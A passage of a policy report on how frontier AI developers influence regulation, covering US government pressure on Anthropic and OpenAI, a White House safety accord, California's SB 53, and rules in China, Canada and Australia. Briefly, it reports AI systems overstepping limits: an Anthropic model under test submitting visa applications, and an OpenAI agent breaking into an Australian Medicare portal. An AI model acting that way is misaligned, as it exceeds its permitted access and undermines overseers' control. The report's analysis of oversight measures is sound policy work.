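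His best evidence is OpenAI's behaviour. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had asked for the change. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

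Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party and has a low opinion of Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute reached much the same conclusion. Its paper *The Fable Fiasco* described the letter to Anthropic as the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed, with even less process. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain, which fits the same pattern.

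The comparison with licensing is still imperfect, but the difference does not help developers. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, gets a decision and can usually appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August 2026 but has not made it public, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or what counts as passing. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under secret rules outsiders might never find out.

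Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the threshold that triggers a review, as they do for the processor speeds at which chip controls apply.

Like AISI's agreements, the system does little about Chinese open-weight models. The August framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it depends on cooperation that Chinese developers have little reason to give. An American company may therefore have to wait for officials to test its model while a Chinese rival publishes a somewhat weaker one.

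Refusing a voluntary commitment carried lighter consequences in 2023 than in 2026. A company that refused to sign Biden's list would have suffered some bad publicity and perhaps made a law slightly more likely. Meta refused to sign the EU code and faced closer scrutiny under a published law. Anthropic refused a request in June 2026 and lost its two best models within hours. It was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court, so it could not easily wait months for a judge to decide whether the letter was lawful. The delay alone would have done enough damage that the government did not need a strong legal case.

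This kind of pressure may also make voluntary testing less informative, because a developer that finds a serious flaw has less reason to report it promptly if officials may respond by switching off the model.

Anthropic has concluded that a law would be safer. Its June statement said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to grant such a power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing listed bills on testing models before release, but they were still proposals. Just Security observed in June that without a law, the Commerce Department may have no tool for dealing with a dangerous model except another private letter.

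### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The signing followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar disclosure by Meta. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's list, did not sign.

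The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
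3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Large companies already control their finances this way. This structure is more useful than the 2023 list because it assigns responsibility for checking whether promises are kept. The Accord notes that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

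He then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which the companies had reason to take seriously after June.

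The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

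These dates at least let outsiders check whether something has happened, which was hard with much of the 2023 list. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write different ones, although they have agreed to meet regularly and develop common practices. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by engaging a firm on 31 December and receive no findings for a year.

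Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken pledge might conceivably count as deception. But the companies made this pledge to the president, not to their customers, so it would be an awkward basis for a case.

### How California turned promises into duties

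California also began by consulting, but it eventually enacted a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut down their models, and undergo yearly audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

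Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and issued their final report in June. They recommended that companies disclose more, that outsiders check those disclosures, that developers report serious incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. Developers could comment like anyone else, but unlike in the EU's process, the experts were not drafting a text that needed the companies' signatures.

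State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of them must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

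The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but before SB 53 a company could abandon its framework whenever a competitor got ahead. Now a company can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it would have preferred a federal law. The bill mostly required what the company said it was already doing, so endorsing it committed Anthropic to little new.

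In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. That would have let a voluntary agreement replace most of the state's law. OpenAI got a much smaller concession, which lets California's emergency services office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

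Developers benefited more from what legislators left out of SB 53. The law doesn't impose a general duty to prevent harm, and it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or to get approval before release. An earlier version would have required independent audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The six signatories of Trump's Accord have therefore promised more on audits than California requires.

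SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The Trump administration can challenge it in court, and Congress could override it, but it remains in force. For now, it gives California a way to enforce the companies' voluntary promises, which the federal government lacks. If a signatory of the Accord writes its new auditor or control standards into its published framework, California could penalise it for ignoring them. The risk of penalties also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

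## What have other countries and international meetings produced?

In 2023, China took only three months to turn a draft on generative AI into a binding rule, softening the text after companies commented. Canada and Australia planned laws and then dropped them, although Australia has since started again. The G7, the Seoul summit and, most recently, a meeting in Paris produced legally unenforceable texts, which many of the same developers endorsed.

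### China: a binding rule, softened after comment

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The public could comment until 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies among those whose feedback appears to have shaped the final version, along with legal experts and research institutes attached to government bodies. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed. Six other agencies co-signed the text, which is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

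The table compares the draft in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Change for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability | Much easier |
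| Quality of training data | Be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve data on the same four counts | Much easier |
| Sources of training data | Developers answer for the legality of their sources | Data and foundation models must have lawful sources | Slightly stricter |
| Intellectual property in training data | Data must not contain infringing content | Developers must not infringe other people's rights | Probably easier |
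| Personal information in training data | Consent or another legal basis | Consent or another legal basis | None |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities | No three-month limit, but a new duty to report |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service | Easier |

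Under the draft, every false statement by a chatbot would have been a breach. No developer could prevent all such errors, because language models generate plausible text that is sometimes wrong. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the accuracy requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". A developer can meet the final requirement by making a serious effort, even if its chatbot makes mistakes.

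Similarly, nobody can check the truth of every page of training data taken from the internet, but a company can show that it filters its sources. The change to the fine mattered less, because Baidu would hardly have noticed a fine of 100,000 yuan (then about $14,000), and the rules still allowed suspension, which was the real threat.

Developers also gained from changes to other clauses. The draft covered research and development as well as use, but the final measures exempt any organisation that does not offer its service to the mainland public, so a company can build and test a model without following them. The CAC also limited security assessments to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and dropped the ban on profiling users from what they type. But it made no important political concessions. Both versions require content to follow "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit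 incitement to overturn the socialist system.

It is harder to say how much of this the companies caused. Sun and Zeng infer the companies' influence from public statements about the draft and the changes that followed. In a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Sheehan gives other reasons: technological and economic shifts had changed how the state weighed political security against AI development, and there was "bureaucratic wrangling" over the text. The agencies that joined the CAC included the ministries for science and for industry, which want Chinese AI companies to grow. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that the final text was published a day after the premier signalled support for big technology firms. As with Trump's AI Action Plan, developers may have been asking for what much of the government already wanted.

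Regulators then took back some of the freedom they had conceded. China already required companies to file details of certain algorithms in an official registry, and the 2023 measures extended this requirement to many chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment paper explains that officials refused to accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, so a registry intended to keep records began to work like a licensing system. Officials and companies negotiated over each model informally and in private. By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly received approval.

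A draft technical standard that October proposed that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable and that less than 4% of each training data set be objectionable. Companies got changes to this standard too. According to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the first version prohibited training on data from blacklisted sources, but later drafts dropped the blacklist.

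Companies can also influence a Chinese rule before officials draft it. In May 2020, when officials were planning to regulate deepfakes, Tencent's research institute published a report proposing the more neutral term "deep synthesis" and warning against overreaction. The CAC used the term in a draft regulation in January 2022. Tencent's proposal may have partly backfired, because its definition also included generated text and image enhancement, which a rule about face-swapping would not have covered. As in other countries, officials can know much less about the technology than the companies do. In one meeting about algorithms, ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language because the officials understood so little of the technical detail.

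The CAC followed a similar course with its rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. It published a draft in December 2025 and a final version on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI (2026) found in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that most changes made compliance easier. For example, the final version dropped the requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user appears suicidal, although companies must still intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

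The final version is stricter about children, however, and bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* adds that the final version introduced fines, whereas the draft had relied mainly on warnings and orders to correct. Although officials had relaxed parts of the rules, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance switched off persona features in their chatbots as the rules took effect on 15 July.

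Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, argues that foreigners underestimate these disputes and that for a Chinese company's policy staff, pushing back against the government is "just part of the job". The results of the Chinese process look similar to those of the European one, since companies got the technically hardest demands removed. But a Chinese company that still objects to a rule is much less likely than a European one to defeat it in court or in parliament. China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have published proposals for one, while two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing one soon.

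### Canada: a code that outlived its bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have put duties on "high-impact" systems but left most of the detail to later regulations. Ministers expected it to take years to come into force, so while the bill was still before Parliament, they turned to a voluntary code to cover generative AI in the meantime.

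Canadian officials consulted on the code for a few weeks in August and September 2023, largely through round tables with companies, academics and civil society groups. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, launched it in Montreal on 27 September. Critics objected more to the idea of a code than to the speed of the process. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support it and wrote that Canada needed more builders and did not need more "referees".

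The code has six themes: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. It sets out more measures for companies that develop a system than for those that only operate one, and it adds further measures for systems open to the public. Developers of public systems commit to having third parties audit them before release, describing the types of data used in training, and providing a free way to detect the systems' output. The audit commitment went further than the promises Biden had obtained two months earlier, which allowed a company's own staff to do much of the testing. But the code didn't appoint anyone to check that audits took place, and it set no date for them.

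The first signatories included Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large models, BlackBerry, OpenText, Telus and several research institutes. IBM and others joined that December. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, whose models Canadians mostly use, were not among the first signatories. Several of them had just signed the White House list and had little to gain from signing a second one in a smaller market.

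Bill C-27 never became law. A House of Commons committee was still examining it, and the government had proposed extensive amendments, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended on 6 January 2025. All unfinished government bills died that day. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The code was meant to apply until the act came into force. Without the act, the code remained voluntary, and most of the largest developers had never signed it.

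### Australia: mandatory guardrails, dropped and partly revived

Australia consulted more thoroughly than Canada. The government published a discussion paper in June 2023, received about 500 submissions, and concluded in January 2024 that voluntary measures would not be enough for high-risk AI. On 5 September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to the most capable general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully predict.

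The proposal left open whether to write the guardrails into existing laws, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI act. Anyone could respond within four weeks, and nearly 300 organisations and individuals did. On the day the proposal was published, Husic also published a voluntary standard with nine of the same ten guardrails, so companies could start early on duties they expected to become law. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have required companies to assess and certify that they complied, while the voluntary one asked them to engage with the people their systems affect.

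The guardrails never became law. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, and that August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. In December the government left them out of its National AI Plan. In *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on risk, it promises to keep checking whether existing laws are suitable and to take "targeted action against specific harms". In April 2026 it told a Senate committee that had called for a dedicated law on high-risk AI that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026).

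Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national AI framework in July. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) describes the framework as covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy. By then an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system, but ministers did not know.

An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, and OpenAI told the Australian government in September. Within days, ministers were considering a duty on AI companies to report such breaches, in laws that would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Albanese complained to Sam Altman directly, and ministers asked government agencies for a rapid review. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

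On 10 November Australian ministers announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that breaches its security and safety duties, refuses independent checks of its models or does not quickly report a cyber incident. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that developers would also have to assess risks, maintain controls during development and after release, and publish their safety frameworks.

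The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Liam Byrne's committee proposed a similar duty in Britain eight days later, but the Australian version would be part of the criminal law. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The new plans are narrower than Husic's in one respect. His guardrails would have covered a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, whereas the November duties apply to the developers of the most advanced models. The plans also test the British government's fear that a law would drive those developers away. Australia is a smaller market than Britain, yet its ministers expect the duties to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier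 AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The ministers have set no date for introducing the legislation, so developers have time to respond, and nothing announced in November binds them yet.

Two rounds of open consultation, 15 months apart, led to no law because ministers abandoned the guardrails. A single incident then brought much of the proposal back in under two months. Officials could draw on the 2024 guardrails when they had to act quickly, so the consultation was not necessarily useless. But the submissions seem to have mattered less than whether ministers thought the danger was real.

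### Hiroshima and Seoul: what companies agreed to

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October its leaders published 11 principles and a longer code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Government officials wrote both, with help from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Companies and others could comment, but the European Commission gave stakeholders in the EU only one week in October to complete a survey on the draft principles.

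Companies had more influence on the reporting scheme. The OECD wrote a questionnaire about how developers carry out the code, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it in 2024. The final version opened in February 2025. Thirteen companies promised to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. The answers are public, so readers can compare companies, but each company describes its own conduct and the OECD does not audit the answers.

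Britain and South Korea negotiated the Frontier AI Safety Commitments directly with companies and announced them at their joint summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. A G7 process could not have persuaded a Chinese company to sign the same text as OpenAI, since China is not a member.

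The Seoul text centers on a method that some of the signatories had invented. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to the dangerous abilities a model acquires. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. At Seoul the other companies promised to write something similar. Each would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not. Signing required little of the three companies that already had such a policy, and it put pressure on their competitors to follow.

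### The Paris Call

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The table compares it with the two older agreements. The details of the Call come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

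| | Hiroshima code and reporting scheme | Seoul commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None in the code; the first reports were due in April 2025 | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Risk threshold | None | Each company sets its own | No common limits |
| Outside checks | The code recommends independent testing; nobody verifies the reports | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
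| Who stayed out | China, as a non-member; Meta and xAI were not among the first 13 companies to promise a report | Most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

Of the three, only the Seoul commitments have both a date and a threshold, so outsiders could later establish that some signatories had missed the deadline. The threshold is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own and can raise it. In doing so, the company is only expected to seek input from "trusted actors", such as its home government, where appropriate. The words "if at all" also let a company meet its commitment on outside scrutiny by explaining that it has none.

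The Paris Call came more than two years after Seoul but is looser on both dates and thresholds. Its main addition is a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. This addresses a real failure, since Australia took about three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. But alerts are only useful if they are quick, and the Call has no time limits like those in California's SB 53 for incident reports.

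The absences are also more serious than they were at Seoul, where Google and Meta both signed. The Call's demands are unlikely to explain why the two companies did not sign this time, because six weeks earlier both had promised Trump to hire external auditors, a firmer commitment than outside testing "where appropriate". The American government did not sign either. A developer that has just negotiated commitments with Washington may see little advantage in making more to Paris.

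## How much do developers change the outcome of a consultation?

Developers often get something close to what they asked for. China's regulator stopped demanding that all chatbot output be accurate, the EU's drafters dropped the check on third-party data, and Trump's AI Action Plan promised the faster permits that Google wanted. But a rule that matches a company's wishes does not prove regulatory capture, because the company may have been right, or the regulator may have agreed with it before any lobbying. Researchers have got better at telling these cases apart, but mostly by studying published comments, and frontier developers do much of their persuading elsewhere.

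### What would prove capture?

For decades, scholars looked for regulatory capture by checking whether officials' decisions matched what an industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argue that it remains very hard to show that capture exists, let alone measure it. The conclusion to their book, hosted by the Tobin Project, argues that simple correlations are no longer good enough evidence. It adds that closer study has cast doubt on some of the most famous cases, and that capture comes in degrees. Full capture is probably rare, if it exists at all.

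Developers' influence is hard to measure because it is the difference between what a regulator did and what it would otherwise have done. As The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains, researchers can observe lobbying but not what would have happened without it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count influence as capture only if the outcome also goes against the public interest, so a company that persuades a ministry to adopt a good policy has influenced it without capturing it.

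The table sets out what a researcher could look for.

| Why a rule might match a company's wishes | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The regulator already agreed | Drafts or speeches from before the lobbying take the same position |
| The company was right | Independent experts with nothing to gain give the same advice |
| Somebody else wanted it too | A ministry, a foreign government or another industry pressed for the same change |
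| Capture | The regulator changed course after hearing from the company, had no good public reason to do so, and kept to the new course |

By this test, the Chinese accuracy rule is a poor example of capture, because no developer could have complied with the draft. The EU's check on third-party data is a better candidate, because the drafters removed it after developers specifically objected to it, though the chairs may have had their own legal doubts about it.

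For AI, people also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of their 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same licensing law is regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* follows the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. On that view, Sam Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency was a warning sign, because licences keep out smaller rivals. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed instead feared that lobbying would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought the theory about barriers to entry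 "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, proposes checking agencies' decisions against an agreed "index" of regulatory capture. According to the article, though, nobody yet has the metrics, or enough qualified auditors to apply them without bias.

### Business comments and American rules

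Most of the numbers come from American rulemaking. Almost none of the rules in the older studies concerned AI, but the method of consultation is the same.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on final rules. The study covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. The larger the share of comments from business, the greater its influence. Earlier studies had found little sign that business had more than its share of influence.

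This imbalance could have an innocent explanation. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies can afford to supply both. They may win more often because they know more, which is a problem only if the information they supply is selective or wrong.

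Attention from elected politicians can limit this influence. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, but that attention from the president made no such difference. Something similar may have happened in the EU, where the code's drafters restored some protection for fundamental rights after members of the European Parliament protested.

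More recent work measures influence by changes to a rule's binding text. An American agency publishes a final rule with a long preamble that explains its reasons and answers comments, but only the text after the preamble is binding. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, using software that compares the meaning of passages to track changes in the binding text. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to that text. Agencies regularly cited comments they went on to reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups.

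Love attributes this to agencies preparing for court. A judge may ask whether an agency considered a serious objection, so the agency answers the objections of the groups most able to sue and keeps the policy it wanted. Those groups seem to be preparing for court too. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised interests sending massive comments that seem designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit, while individuals mostly join mass campaigns that give officials little new information.

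A long official reply to a company is therefore poor evidence that the company got its way. The same caution applies to the CMA's account of its feedback on AI principles, which records many more comments than changes. But Love's findings do not rule out business influence. About a third of the citations came with a change, and the other two-thirds do not show whether companies had influenced the proposal before the agency published it.

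Companies do seem to influence the rules of the US securities regulator, the SEC. *Comments That Count* (2026) examined letters about its rules on corporate governance. The SEC was more likely to cite letters from public companies in its final rules, and the letters led to material changes in the direction the companies wanted, especially when they argued for management's side. The companies that wrote often had weaker governance themselves. This is stronger evidence of regulatory capture than a correlation between letters and rule changes alone, because these companies had a private reason to resist stricter rules, though the SEC could still have found their arguments persuasive.

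The outcome also depends on what commenters ask for. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language but to a much smaller share of substantive requests. They rarely changed a policy when commenters challenged its legal basis, although they answered those comments at the greatest length. Counting accepted comments therefore overstates the influence of consultation.

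A company's allies may matter as much as what it asks for. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially when these come from coalitions of very different organisations. This gives companies a reason to fund allies. The economist Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors found that charities that had received grants from a company wrote comments more like the company's than other charities did. They also found that an agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to a company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented too.

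Love's warning applies here too, because the discussion of a rule is not its binding text. The finding still complicates every study that sorts commenters by type, since some of the influence attributed to charities may belong to their donors. Frontier developers fund a good deal of outside research, but nobody has yet repeated this analysis for AI.

### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

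If AI companies practised information capture through their comments, those comments should be unusually dense with technical material. Tran and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model" and kept the 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They discarded comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and appended documents, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments.

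The researchers marked every citation in 107 comments by hand. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separate instructions for finding hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and checked its output against their own markup. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the format, and about 80% of what it returned was correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

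Longer comments contain more citations, so the statistical model adjusted for length. It also adjusted for organisations that comment often and for dockets that attract more citations. The table shows how many citations each group supplied for every citation from a business.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | About 3.4 |
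| Government bodies | 2.2 | About 5.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. The expected number of citations to research articles was 83% lower, and to legal sources 94% lower. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They also point out that these companies call for "evidence-based policymaking".

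The finding is convincing about flooding, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of what companies told the government, because the researchers counted citations rather than information. If a developer wrote that a proposed test would take six weeks and cost $4 million, it would be giving the regulator facts that are unavailable elsewhere, but the researchers would record nothing. They would count a university's citations of ten published papers, which officials could have looked up themselves.

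The study also doesn't isolate frontier developers. The business group contains 709 comments from all kinds of companies, and OpenAI or Google may write differently from the rest. The companies' trade associations cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing from experience and associations making the legal case.

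More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations.

Universities cited their own research at the highest rate. It made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. The paper's discussion section incorrectly says that businesses did this most often. When businesses did cite their own staff's research, 64% of it was in preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. However, the business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI, making up 42% of all the research that commenters cited.

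Companies can achieve information capture by withholding information from regulators as well as by flooding them with it, and a sparse comment is consistent with withholding. Experts described companies overloading officials in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but in nine they described companies managing what officials could learn. They mentioned, for instance, how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 and how little developers disclose about their training data. A study of companies' comments cannot measure what they left out. Tran and colleagues also do not know what effect any of the citations had, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

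### Who answered in the United States, Colombia and Australia?

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied whether governments listened to ordinary people in three public consultations on AI. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, consulted on open-weight models. Colombia consulted on a draft national roadmap, and Australia on the 2023 discussion paper that led to its proposed guardrails.

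| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Five weeks | Nine days | Two months |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| From individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% |
| From companies | 9% | 25%, including other private-sector bodies | 24% |
| Largest group | Individuals | Academics | Individuals |
| What the government published afterwards | A report that mentioned the comments but not their effect | A final roadmap, six days later | A response linking concerns to planned measures |

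Only 30 of the 326 responses to the NTIA's consultation came from companies, but that count makes the American process look more open than it was. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. A developer's policy team can answer all of them, while most participants answered only a few, and some seemed confused by the number. Officials announced the consultation mainly through an executive order, a government journal and speeches at Washington think tanks, so most of the people who heard about it were insiders.

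Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was responsive, and this is a fair judgement of Colombia. Its science ministry told them by email that it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and listed no changes. One participant had trouble finding the draft.

The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which also held a town hall for 345 people and eleven round tables. The government cited particular submissions in its response and set up a temporary expert group that people had asked for. Ministers later proposed mandatory guardrails and then abandoned them, so Australians influenced a proposal but have not yet influenced a law.

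The American case shows that a match between comments and policy proves little about who influenced the policy. Anonymous individuals who responded to the NTIA's consultation strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. That advice also suited Meta, which releases open models. Because the NTIA never explained what difference the comments made, nobody can say whether it listened to the public, to Meta or to neither.

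In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Influence without a comment letter

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They asked which channels AI companies were using to influence American policy. Six came up most often:

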